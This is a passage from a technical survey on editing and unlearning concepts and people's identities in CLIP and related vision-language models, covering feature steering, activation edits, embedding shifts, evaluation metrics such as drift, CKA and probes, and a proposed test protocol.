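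A similar share of the network's own neurons were steerable, but each layer has only 768 neurons. In a sample of a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the features, steering the neurons gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 550 for the features.

The score can't distinguish a feature that promotes two related words from one that promotes two unrelated words, such as "carrot" and "organization". It also depends on the vocabulary, so a feature for Keller's face could look useless if her name is not on the list. Finally, it measures the effect of raising a feature, whereas making the model forget a person requires suppressing one.

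Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test with LLaVA. They gave it a blank white image, raised the activation of one feature in its CLIP encoder, asked for a one-word description, and compared the answer with the feature's automatic label. Of 65,536 features, 18.84% scored above average both for matching a clear concept and for steering the answer. Because the cut-offs are averages, this figure isn't comparable with the 10–15% above.

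They also found that many concepts have no feature, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to edit a particular concept. The autoencoder covered 96.3% of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 28.0% of 20,000 common English words. It even missed 27% and 45% of the concepts on two lists drawn from ImageNet, the collection it was trained on. A private individual who never appears in ImageNet is much less likely to have a feature.

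### Suppressing a misleading cue

Joseph and colleagues then used suppression to correct CLIP. On CelebA, blond hair caused errors when CLIP classified celebrities by gender. They selected the features that were more active on average for blond people than for others, by at least a threshold $\tau$, and set them to zero in one layer at a time. They did the same for land and water backgrounds in Waterbirds. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the group of images that CLIP classified worst. Under the strict rule, they chose $\tau$ to raise both overall accuracy and the worst group's accuracy. Under the looser rule, they accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

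| Task | Before | Strict rule | Best layer | Looser rule | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.78 | 81.11 | 7 and 8 | 86.67 | 9 |
| Waterbirds | 22.43 | 24.61 | 2 | 36.60 | 5 |

The gains under the strict rule are small. The CelebA percentages are all consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs, in which case the improvement from 77.78% to 81.11% would be six photographs. That improvement is also the best among 58 combinations of layer and autoencoder. For Waterbirds, the main results table lists an overall accuracy of 71.95% next to the 24.61%, but the full results show that the two figures come from different autoencoders. The autoencoder that reached 24.61% had an overall accuracy of 68.99%, almost the same as the original 68.81%.

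The controls are more convincing. Under the strict rule, suppressing random features never raised the worst group's accuracy on either task, and suppressing the network's own neurons raised it in only one layer. So the selected features carry the misleading cue, even if removing them helps only a little. Random suppression also left overall accuracy on CelebA within 0.14 points of the original, which suggests that the reconstruction error stayed in place, as Joseph and colleagues' formula for the decomposition implies.

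They suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with other information, while local cues such as hair are easier to separate in later layers. The order is the same under both rules, but two tasks are weak evidence of a general pattern.

To keep written words from misleading CLIP, they zeroed 495 features in the last layer, about 1% of the dictionary. Some of these features became more active when the researchers printed a false label on a photograph, and the rest point in similar directions to those. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The table compares this method with Defense-Prefix, an existing method that adds a learned token to the caption, on the three test sets used for suppressing lexical heads. It shows the percentage of objects that CLIP named correctly.

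| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Features suppressed | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Suppression alone beats Defense-Prefix on only one set, by one point, although the paper claims state-of-the-art performance. Combining the two methods is more useful, and easy because Defense-Prefix changes the text side and suppression changes the image side.

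All three tasks concern broad attributes. Nobody tested whether CLIP could still name the celebrities in CelebA, or whether suppressing a feature could stop it from naming them.

### One feature at a time in LLaVA

Pach and colleagues tested how editing single features changed LLaVA's output. They trained an autoencoder on patch tokens from layer 22 of a 24-layer CLIP encoder and inserted it between the encoder and the language model. They then set the chosen feature to a fixed value in every patch.

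In one demonstration, they showed LLaVA a white image, asked for a short love poem, and raised the value of a feature that responds to pencils. As the value increased, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and then became entirely about pencils. In another, LLaVA described a cutting board with knives and strawberries. When they pushed the "knife" feature below zero, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still mentioned the board and the strawberries. Similarly, it called a laptop a computer monitor before leaving it out.

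The autoencoder's own features don't go below zero, so setting one to a negative value goes beyond deleting it and pushes each patch away from the concept, including patches that never showed it. This may explain why the suppression worked so visibly, but it also makes side effects more likely.

For a broader test of insertion, they raised 1,000 features one at a time on the white image and asked for a one-word description each time. They then measured the similarity in CLIP's space between each word and the images that most activate the feature. Steering raised this similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Correct pairs of images and class names average 0.283, so steering closed about two thirds of the gap. Ten features tested on 1,000 ordinary photographs gave a similar result. The evidence for suppression is limited to the two examples.

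These edits decode the changed list without adding the error back, so every image loses some information along with the target. Like the weight edits that removed celebrities, the examples show that an edit inside CLIP's encoder can control what LLaVA reports. But they are all of objects, so they don't show that a single feature can control a person's name.

### A CLIP model with features for people

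Qin and colleagues built sparsity into CLIP itself, which avoids the reconstruction problem. They widened the final projection to 55,296 features, added a ReLU so that none could be negative, and trained the model from scratch with a contrastive loss. In the version they used for steering, under 0.5% of the features are active for a typical input. That version reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.0% for an ordinary model trained for comparison. In retrieval, it ranked the right photograph first for 41.8% of captions, against 45.5% for the ordinary model.

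Images and captions share these features, so running a word through the text encoder identifies its feature. The model has a feature that responds only to David Beckham and another for Lionel Messi. During training, the Beckham feature responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, and finally to Beckham. Apart from the Trump neuron in the original CLIP, these features are the clearest sign that a single unit in an encoder can represent one person.

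However, Qin and colleagues didn't test switching off the Beckham feature alone. In their steering experiments, they attached the encoder to a language model and used 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they set the strongest features of the true label to zero and raised those of a randomly chosen label. The model's answers moved away from the true label and towards the new one. Because they made both changes together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of suppression. The answers moved further from the true label when the new concept was stronger, so the new concept must account for part of the effect.

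Strong boosting also made the language model produce abnormally long answers, and the risk of this rose sharply with the number of features changed. Qin and colleagues recommend a strength of 2.0 and changing no more than one or two features. With these settings, they made the model describe a dog as a cat and omit a password.

Even a feature that belongs to one person may not be enough to make the model forget them. With no negative numbers in either embedding, the match between an image and a caption is a sum of terms that are all zero or positive:

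$$\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf t=\sum_k v_k t_k.$$

Suppose Keller had her own feature in such a model, and her photograph scored 0.30 for her name, with 0.18 from that feature and 0.12 from shared features for her profession and hair. If the shared features add only 0.10 to the photograph's score for Maria Costa's name, zeroing Keller's own feature still leaves Keller's name in first place, with 0.12. The method also requires training a new model, here on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs, so it can't edit a CLIP model that is already in use.

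### Adding a concept that has no feature

Kulkarni and colleagues add missing concepts by letting the user name them. They discard the features that score worst for interpretability and steering, keeping 30,000, and train a second set with one feature for each missing concept on the user's list. Each new feature learns to respond to the images that CLIP matches to the concept's name. Training also makes the decoder add the concept to the activation in a form the encoder can detect.

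In the white-image test on LLaVA, the average steering score rose from 0.203 to 0.250. Most of the gain comes from removing bad features, since the 30,000 that were kept average 0.252 and the new ones only 0.219. The new features are still better than the original average, and they cover concepts that would otherwise be missing. Some work well, such as "mansion", which makes LLaVA answer "mansion" when raised, but others fail, such as "canine", which gives "computer".

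The procedure couldn't add Nadia Brandt as it stands, because CLIP supplies the training labels and doesn't know her. A user would have to supply labelled photographs instead. There is also a difference between inserting a concept and recognising it. If someone raises a "Brandt" feature for every image, the model will report Brandt in a blank page, just as LLaVA wrote about pencils. To recognise her, the intervention has to depend on the image. It could take the form

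$$v'=v+\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf w\cdot v-\theta)\,\mathbf d,$$

where $\mathbf w$ detects her face, $\theta$ is a threshold, and $\mathbf d$ moves the activation towards her name. If her photographs give $\mathbf w\cdot v=0.9$, everyone else's stay below 0.6, and $\theta$ is 0.7, only her photographs change. This is the same arrangement as a hidden unit in an MLP layer, with $\mathbf w$ as its key and $\mathbf d$ as its value. It therefore has the same difficulty as adding her through the weights, which is to find a $\mathbf w$ that responds to her in every light and not to her sister. None of these studies tried it.

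### Swapping one concept for another

An edit can also replace a concept. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe pictures in words, and found attention heads in the language part that transcribe printed text. When the researchers pointed these heads at a bird's wing, the model answered "feathers". They added up the matrices of these heads and inverted the result, keeping only its strongest directions, to get a vector $\mathbf v_c$ for any concept $c$ whose name is a single token. The swap is

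$$a'=a-\lambda\,\mathbf v_{\text{old}}+\alpha\lambda\,\mathbf v_{\text{new}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{a\cdot\mathbf v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert\mathbf v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}.$$

Here $a$ is the activation of an image token, and $\lambda$ measures how much of the old concept that activation contains. Where the old concept is absent, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the edit changes almost nothing, so the same formula can be applied to every image token in every layer.

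When the researchers replaced the concept "ant" with "iPod", a model described a photograph of an ant as an iPod resting on a plant stem, with a glossy, reddish-brown finish that evidently came from the ant. When they replaced a tractor with a revolver, the model still recognised the wheels, licence plate and driver, and described a revolver modified to look like a classic car. Replacing the concept of a person might similarly change Keller's name but leave her hair, clothes and companions in the description, which could be enough for a reader to identify her.

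Feucht and colleagues tested 256 ImageNet pictures and had another language model grade the descriptions. They had to add the new concept more strongly than they removed the old one ($\alpha>1$), perhaps because other traces of the old concept remained. In an earlier sweep of settings, an $\alpha$ of 10 damaged the rest of the description. The tests used only objects with single-token names, but most people's full names take several tokens. The edit also happens after the image has entered the language model, so it would not affect a search engine that uses only an image encoder.

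### Shifting the final embedding

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, edited CLIP's output itself. Their images show one of ten colour words printed in one of ten inks, such as "RED" in blue. They averaged the embeddings of all images that share a word or an ink, on the dimensions that respond consistently to it, to get a vector $\mu$ for each. To turn one concept into another, they subtracted the old vector and added the new one:

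$$E'=E-\mu_{\text{old}}+\mu_{\text{new}}.$$

The edit counts as a success if the embedding ends up closer to a caption for the new concept than to one for the old. Changing the written word succeeded for all the pairs, and changing the ink succeeded for 36.67%, which fits 33 of the 90 possible pairs. Teker and colleagues attribute the difference to the word vectors being about twice as long on average as the ink vectors (6.36 against 2.99), and to the ink vectors being nearly the same as each other (average similarity 0.79), so that subtracting one and adding another hardly moves the embedding. They caution that their averages may capture colour poorly, so a better method might succeed more often.

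Faces may well behave more like ink colours than like words, because the average embeddings of two women's portraits share everything that makes them portraits of women. This is a guess based on synthetic pictures of colour names, and nobody has measured it for faces.

A fixed shift has another weakness that the success rate doesn't show. If an operator adds the same vector $\mathbf s$ to every image embedding, each image's score for a caption $\mathbf t$ becomes

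$$(\mathbf v+\mathbf s)\cdot\mathbf t=\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf t+\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf t.$$

The last term is the same for all images. The shift can make "Anna Keller" score below other names as a label, but a search for her name would still rank her photographs first, apart from small effects of the changed vector lengths. To avoid this, the operator would have to recognise her photographs first and shift only those. Suppressing a feature doesn't have this problem, because it subtracts more from images where the feature is stronger.

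### What happens when the intervention stops

An activation edit has to be applied each time CLIP runs because, unlike a weight edit, it is not saved in the model file. Without it, CLIP recognises Keller exactly as before. Activation edits suit a company that runs CLIP on its own servers. The company can reverse a mistaken removal at once, weaken one that causes side effects, or apply it only for some users. Several removals can also be active together without successive changes to the same matrix, although they may still interfere with one another inside the network.

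Changing activations offers little protection for a model that others can download, since anyone can leave out the extra step. Weight edits are harder to undo, at least for people who don't have the original CLIP.

As with an edit to the final projection, suppressing Keller in CLIP's final embedding would not affect LLaVA.

An operator can sometimes make a successful activation edit permanent. With a ReLU autoencoder and the error kept, suppressing feature $k$ comes down to

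$$v'=v-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathbf w_k\cdot(v-b)\bigr)\,n_k,$$

where $\mathbf w_k$ is the column of $W_{\text{enc}}$ for that feature. The other 49,151 features drop out of the calculation, so the operator could discard the rest of the autoencoder and build this one unit into the network. It would then go wherever the model goes, although anyone who found the extra unit could take it out again.

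## Measuring what an edit removed and what it damaged

Most evidence for the edits described so far, whether to weights or to activations, consists of two scores, forget accuracy and average accuracy on a general dataset such as ImageNet. An edit can do well on both and still impair recognition of people who resemble the target, or leave the target easy to find by other means. A sound test needs more kinds of input, and measures that show where a change happened as well as how large it was.

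### What an average hides

ImageNet's usual test set has 1,000 classes with 50 images each. If an edit takes one class from 60% accuracy to 0 and changes nothing else, the average falls by

$$\frac{60}{1000}=0.06\text{ points},$$

or 30 images out of 50,000. Ten related classes could each lose 30 points, and the average would fall by only 0.3. SLUG's loss of 0.16 points on ImageNet looks negligible, but wiping out two such classes and most of a third would cost about as much. A tiny loss in every class would give the same figure.

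Gains also cancel losses in the average. Suppose CLIP mislabels 300 images after the edit that it labelled correctly before, and correctly labels 270 that it previously got wrong. The average again falls by 0.06 points, although the edit changed the result for 570 images. The predictions used to compute the two averages are enough to count the changes in each direction and to list the classes that lost the most accuracy.

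Testing an edit on a single dataset can miss even enormous damage. Zhang and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to make a convolutional CLIP forget CIFAR-10's airplanes. Accuracy on airplanes fell to 0, and accuracy on the CIFAR-10 classes to be kept rose from 70.4% to 92.6%. But accuracy fell from 59.8% to 0.3% on ImageNet and from 60.9% to 1.1% on a dataset of food photographs.

### The inputs a test needs

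The table sets out four groups of inputs for an edit that removes Anna Keller.

| Inputs | Examples | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The entity in every form | New photographs from other years and angles, drawings, her name on a badge | How well each form still matches her name |
| Look-alikes and related entities | Her sister, colleagues, people with similar names | Accuracy for each person, and which names her photographs now receive |
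| Unrelated inputs | Landscapes, furniture, animals | Accuracy for each class, and how far the embeddings moved |
| Tasks that use the encoder | Image search, LLaVA's answers | Each task's own score before and after |

Testing an edit on new photographs that resemble those used to make it reveals very little. In *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2025) removed "dog" from a small CLIP model by training it to push matching images and captions apart. Accuracy on dogs fell from 66.4% to 21.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.2% to 31.5% on a set of pet photographs. On STL-10, another collection of everyday objects and animals, the edited model still labelled 83.1% of dogs correctly.

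The control for written names is a stranger's photograph with Keller's name on a badge, because a badge on her own photograph would test her face and the lettering together. If the badge makes the stranger's photograph match "Anna Keller", CLIP can still recognize her name from the lettering.

Forget accuracy is a poor measure for any of these forms, since it depends on which other names are on the list. A better one compares two photographs against the same name. Pick one photograph of Keller and one of a comparable stranger at random, and let $s$ be the similarity to the caption with her name:

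$$A=\Pr\bigl[s(x_{\text{Keller}})>s(x_{\text{stranger}})\bigr].$$

$A$ should be close to 100% before the edit and close to 50% after a successful removal, when her name fits her photographs no better than it fits anyone else's. A value near 0 is also a failure, because her photographs could then be identified by their unusually poor match to her name. $A$ also detects a fixed shift of every image embedding, which forget accuracy misses. When the goal is to add a person, $A$ should approach 100%, even when her photographs are compared with her sister's.

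Tests on objects can be adapted to check how an edit affects look-alikes. Lin and colleagues tested ICED on 17 groups of related ImageNet classes, removing one subgroup from each group and keeping three others. For people, a tester could choose those whose photographs are closest to Keller's in the unedited model. Edits on the text side need a separate list of people with similar names. The tester should fix both lists before the edit, so that nobody can later pick only the people it left unharmed.

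The unedited model's mistakes help predict which other concepts an edit may damage. Pujol Vidal and colleagues also removed "dog" from MERU, a relative of CLIP that places its embeddings in a curved (hyperbolic) space. The edited model labelled most dogs as cats, but it also became worse at recognizing horses. The original MERU had already confused horses with dogs, so the edit apparently affected them as if they were dogs. A table of which labels replaced which would show this, whereas an average would show only that recognition had worsened somewhere. For people, the same table would show whose names the model gives to Keller's photographs.

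### Drift, search and the price of an edit

Embedding drift registers movements too small to change the top label. If $\mathbf v$ is an image's embedding before the edit and $\mathbf v'$ its embedding afterwards, the drift is

$$D(x)=1-\cos(\mathbf v,\mathbf v').$$

For a removal on the image side, drift should be large for Keller and close to zero for everyone else. The shift of a group's average embedding, $\Delta=\bar{\mathbf v}'-\bar{\mathbf v}$, is also useful. If all of Joan Reid's photographs move the same way, $\Delta$ is large and the photographs still match one another. If they scatter, $\Delta$ may be close to zero even though the edit has damaged her embeddings more.

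Researchers who study unlearning often compare two models by centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. The rows of $X$ hold one model's embeddings for a set of images, the rows of $Y$ hold the other's, and each has its average subtracted:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\mathsf T},YY^{\mathsf T}\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F}.$$

The matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$ contains the dot products between image embeddings, so CKA measures how closely the two models match in which images they represent as similar. A value of 1 means that the two models' matrices are proportional. CKA is useful for image search, but a test of CLIP also needs to measure drift. If an edit rotated every image embedding in the same way, the similarities between images wouldn't change and CKA would stay at 1. The text embeddings wouldn't have moved, however, so every caption could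 match the wrong image.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) computes CKA at each depth of the network to find which layers unlearning affects most. For a locate-and-edit method, the same measurement would show how far a change to one matrix carries into later layers.

Search tests should include queries by name and by photograph. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches whose top result is correct. Mean average precision (mAP) also counts how highly the other correct results rank. Both depend heavily on how many images the search covers. In *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, Zakharov (2025) added 75,000 unrelated faces to a test that matches frontal photographs to profiles, and the unedited model's rank-1 accuracy fell from 97.5% to 74.1%. Scores from before and after an edit are therefore comparable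 only if both searches cover the same images.

To compare methods that make different numbers of edits, one can divide the damage by the successes:

$$\text{cost per edit}=\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}}{\text{number of successful edits}}.$$

By this measure, X-Edit lost 0.52 points per correction on one liver task (5.68 points for 11 corrections) and 0.011 on skin images (1.00 point for 92 corrections). The measure is most informative when success is judged on new images and accuracy is measured on look-alikes. It should also be tracked as edits accumulate, because an average over many edits can hide a sudden collapse like AlphaEdit's between 2,000 and 5,000 edits.

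### How far forgetting spreads

In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) tested whether removing a class from one kind of picture also removes it from others. They used 26 classes of object from DomainNet, each in four of the dataset's visual styles: photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings. For each image, their model gives every label a number called an energy and picks the label with the lowest. To make the model forget tigers in sketches, they trained it to raise the energy of the label "tiger" for those sketches, with penalties for changing the rest.

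The full method also includes a term to make the model forget other images in proportion to how much they resemble the sketches, as measured by a separate image encoder. The table compares this method with gradient ascent, which has no such term, and with a model retrained from scratch without the sketches of that class. All figures are percentages.

| Class removed | Method | Error on its sketches | Error on its other pictures | Accuracy on other classes, before | After |
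|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Retraining | 19.9 | 3.3 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Tiger | Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 85.3 |
| Tiger | Full method | 96.1 | 83.7 | 96.0 | 76.7 |
| Lion | Retraining | 46.7 | 4.1 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| Lion | Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 70.0 |
| Lion | Full method | 99.4 | 98.5 | 95.9 | 80.9 |
| Scissors | Retraining | 54.9 | 4.5 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
| Scissors | Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 72.4 |
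| Scissors | Full method | 100.0 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 77.2 |

Forgetting spread to the other three styles every time, but the full method includes a term designed to spread it. The gradient-ascent results are better evidence that forgetting spreads without that term. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the spread to the layers that all four styles share. They also switched off the spreading term in the tiger experiment. Accuracy on the other classes still fell to 82.8%, about 13 points below its starting value, but they don't report the error on other pictures of tigers for that version.

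The retrained model recognised 80% of the tiger sketches without having trained on them, because it had learned what tigers look like from photographs and paintings. If a removal request covered only Keller's portraits, CLIP might still recognise her in drawings even after being completely retrained without them.

The edits also damaged similar classes. Under the full method, removing tigers lowered accuracy on lions by 75%, and removing scissors lowered accuracy on pliers by 46%. In the tiger run, classes with a similarity above 0.25 lost a median of 28%, compared with 11% for the rest. Similarity therefore helps identify which classes are at risk, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy each will lose. Removing lions lowered accuracy on tigers by only 9%, although the measured similarity between the two was nearly the same in both runs (0.55 and 0.56).

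On CIFAR-10, Ahmed and colleagues left out the spreading term and removed each of the ten classes separately. The model completely stopped recognising the removed class, and average accuracy on the other nine fell from 69.8% to 68.7%. One similar class could still have lost 10 points within that average. When they removed cats, average accuracy on the other classes rose from 71.0% to 72.5%, probably because the model no longer mislabelled some dogs and other animals as cats.

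These results come from a small network with a fixed list of labels. In CLIP, forgetting doesn't always spread as far. When Zhang and colleagues removed blurry airplanes, the edit barely affected sharper photographs of airplanes. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that some spread to look-alikes might be welcome when the target is a person's face, since it would make the face harder to reconstruct. However, the people who resemble the target didn't request the edit and might object to being affected by it.

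### A broken link or lost information

In this invented example, an edit can bring forget accuracy to zero either by breaking the link between Keller's face and her name or by removing whatever the encoder used to tell her face from others. The encoder can still distinguish her photographs from other people's after the first kind of edit, but not after the second.

| Average similarity of Keller's photographs to | Before | Link broken | Face dispersed |
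|---|---|---|---|
| The caption "Anna Keller" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The best-matching other name | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| One another | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| The closest photograph of someone else | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Neither edited model identifies her by name. But in a search using a photograph of her, the first model usually ranks her other photographs above everyone else's (0.79 against 0.62), while the second usually ranks a stranger's photograph first.

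Zakharov found the first pattern in a network trained to recognise faces. He measured the third row of the table directly, as a compactness score. For a person with $n$ photographs it is

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(\mathbf v_i,\mathbf v_j).$$

He removed ten randomly chosen people with several existing methods. Random labelling, which trains the network to assign the wrong identities to the forget set, cut accuracy on those people from 98.2% to 0%. Their compactness stayed at 0.615, and searching with a photograph still found the right person first 98.2% of the time.

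His own method trains the encoder to move photographs of the same person apart. It lowered compactness to 0.089 and mAP from 88.7% to 17.8%. As a side effect, mAP on the frontal-to-profile test fell by about 1.8 points. The top result was still the right person in 67% of searches, partly because some photographs were near-duplicates. This encoder was trained only to tell faces apart, so its clusters are probably tighter than CLIP's.

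A linear probe tests for the same thing by training a simple classifier on the frozen encoder's embeddings, using the true labels, and checking whether it can identify the removed class. On the CLIP model that Pujol Vidal and colleagues edited, a probe identified 85.2% of CIFAR-10's dogs, while the model itself matched 21.2% of them to the word "dog". They concluded that the edit disconnected images from text and left the visual features largely in place. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) uses a variant that labels each image by its nearest neighbours, which requires no training.

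However, a high probe score does not by itself show that an encoder still retains a removed class, because a good encoder can separate things it has never seen. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) includes the necessary comparison with a model trained from scratch without the class. The table shows accuracy on one removed class, in per cent.

| Model | CIFAR-10, own output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, own output | CIFAR-100, probe |
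|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0 | 77.4 | 0 | 85.2 |
| SalUn | 0 | 92.6 | 0 | 77.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the probe did 15 points better on the SalUn model than on the retrained model, which had never seen the class. This is good evidence that the SalUn model kept something it had learned from the class. On CIFAR-100, the probe did worse on the SalUn model than on the retrained one, so its 77.8% is not evidence that anything was left over. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) therefore counts a probe's success as leftover information only where it exceeds a baseline. Pujol Vidal and colleagues list no such baseline for their 85.2%.

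Gao and colleagues also tested a version of SalUn that changes only the final layer. On CIFAR-10, it again reduced forget accuracy to zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, slightly higher than with the full version. The equivalent in CLIP is to move the text vector for a name.

Retrained models also differ from one another, since training starts from random weights. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten models without the forgotten class to see how much they normally vary. They then used CKA to measure how closely other models resembled these ten on images of that class. Another retrained model scored 0.800 on average, and the original model scored 0.580. SSD reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0 and kept 97.4% accuracy on the others, but it scored only 0.603, barely closer to the retrained models than the original was. Yong and colleagues treat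 a score outside the normal range as a sign of incomplete forgetting, but they don't take a score within it as proof of success.

Retraining a full-size CLIP ten times to check one removal is impractical. A baseline that takes less compute would be photographs of people known to be absent from its training data. If Keller's photographs cluster no more tightly than theirs after the edit, the encoder represents her as it would someone it wasn't trained on. That may satisfy a request to be forgotten, but she could still be found, because an encoder can match two photographs of a person who wasn't in its training data. Preventing such matches requires spreading the embeddings of her photographs further apart than the baseline, as Zakharov tried to do, with a greater risk of damaging how the encoder represents people who resemble her.

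### Identities that came back

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested whether 13 unlearning methods really remove people's identities from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They chose three celebrities to remove and seven to keep. The table gives some of the results, in per cent, before any attempt to recover the removed identities. The last column averages four general tests.

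| Model | Names removed people | Same, question reworded | Says yes when asked if it is them | Names kept people | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.3 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 81.1 | 59.9 |
| SLUG | 4.3 | 25.3 | 88.7 | 21.3 | 26.3 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 | 7.0 | 93.0 | 40.3 | 58.8 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 99.1 | 60.5 |

With SLUG and RAZOR, the model rarely named the removed people when asked directly, but it usually agreed when the question included the name. A model that says yes to everything would do the same, so such a test also needs questions whose right answer is no. That explanation is plausible for SLUG, whose general score was low. Both methods also damaged the model's ability to identify the people it was meant to keep, far more than their developers' own tests would suggest. The settings may not have suited this model. HFRU, which trains only the vision encoder,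 did much better, but it comes from the same research group as the comparison.

Lin and colleagues then tried to restore the removed identities. With indirect hints, the models edited by SLUG and RAZOR named the removed people more often. Further training on related data also restored recognition for most methods, and very little of it was enough to undo SLUG's edit. Training on unrelated pictures did not restore the identities and mainly harmed recognition of the kept people. The researchers conclude that many methods hide knowledge rather than remove it.

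The results with hints are weaker evidence than those with further training, because a hint contains information of its own. Hints also helped the unedited model, which named the person in 77.3% of the photographs without them and 89.7% with them. Giving the same hint with a stranger's photograph would show how much of the answer comes from the hint. These tests also used a complete question-answering model, so they don't establish how easily the same identities would return in CLIP alone.

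### A test protocol

Researchers need to choose an edit's strength on separate images from those they use to report its results. Suppose ten strengths all leave true accuracy on look-alikes at 58%, and a researcher scores each on a different sample of 100 photographs. The scores will typically vary by about 5 points around 58%, and the best of the ten will average about 66%. Reporting that best score would overstate the edit's accuracy on look-alikes by about 8 points. SLUG chose its edit strength using some of its test images.

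A recognition rate of zero is also less certain when the test set is small. If CLIP recognises Keller in none of 20 independent photographs, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 photographs, the upper limit is about 1%.

A test along these lines would cover the gaps described above:

1. Divide the entity's pictures into three sets, one to compute the edit, one to choose its layer and strength, and one for the final test. Keep pictures from the same event together, so that near-duplicates don't end up in different sets.
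2. Use the unedited model to pick look-alikes, related people and similar names. Set aside separate pictures of them for choosing and for testing.
3. Define success in advance. For a removal, $A$ might have to fall between 45% and 55% on new photographs, on drawings and on pictures of the written name, each scored separately. If the person must also be unfindable by photograph, set a limit for image search too.
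4. Choose the layer and strength, fix them, and run the final test once.
5. Report accuracy for each person and class, the largest losses, the number of labels that changed in each direction, and the drift for each group. Add searches by name and by photograph, a probe with its baseline, and at least one task that uses the encoder's patch tokens.
6. Run everything on the unedited model as well, and on an edit to the best of several random layers, with as many attempts as the located layer had.
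7. Repeat the test for many entities, alone and in sequence, and record the cost per successful edit as the edits accumulate.
8. Check whether the removed identity returns after ordinary further training, and have people who did not design the edit try to recover it.

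## Image encoders and language models compared

A language model and CLIP's image encoder both have attention heads, MLP layers and a residual stream, so the update formulas of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit would run on either. The difficulty is choosing the inputs to those formulas. The table below includes CLIP's text encoder as a middle case because it takes words as input, like a language model, but outputs an embedding, like the image encoder.

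| | GPT-style language model | CLIP's text encoder | CLIP's image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What identifies the subject | The last token of the name | The last token of the name | Many patches, in a different arrangement in each photograph |
| Output | A score for every possible next word | A vector from the end-of-text token | A vector from the CLS token |
| A paraphrase | A reworded prompt | Another caption with the same name | Another photograph of the same person |
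| Neighbours | Similar subjects | Similar names | Similar faces, and whatever else is in the picture |
| What an edit can protect | Inputs sampled from text | Inputs sampled from captions | Inputs sampled from images, for every token or only for the CLS token |

The outputs differ less than the table suggests, because a language model also outputs a long list of numbers. An edit can disturb any of them, even though ROME's main test compares only two words. The outputs differ more in how people use them. A search engine may have stored the embeddings of millions of photographs, computed with the unedited CLIP. If an edit moves embeddings in general, the embeddings of new photographs no longer match the stored ones properly, and the operator has to process the whole collection again.

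The end-of-text token summarises a caption much as the CLS token summarises an image, according to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026). Each token summarises its whole input, so neither is a natural place to look for a particular subject.

### One key or thousands

ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, a position that every sentence naming the subject has.

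Photographs have no such position. In 20 photographs of Anna Keller, the invented woman in the earlier examples, the same patch may show her forehead in one and a wall in another. A vision transformer with 196 patches and a CLS token offers 197 candidate keys for each photograph, or 3,940 in total.

The formula shows what a good key would have to do. After a rank-one edit built from the key $k_*$, an input $k$ receives this share of the intended change:

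$$g(k)=\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*}.$$

The share should be close to 1 for every photograph of Keller and close to 0 for photographs of other people. In this invented example, the first number in each key measures what all portraits have in common, the second measures Keller's identity, and the third measures pose.

| Photograph | Key | Share, using her frontal photograph as $k_*$ | Share, using the average of her two photographs | Share, using the average and a suitable $C$ |
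|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller, from the front | (2, 1, 1) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keller, in profile | (2, 1, −1) | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| A stranger, from the front | (2, 0, 1) | 83% | 80% | 20% |

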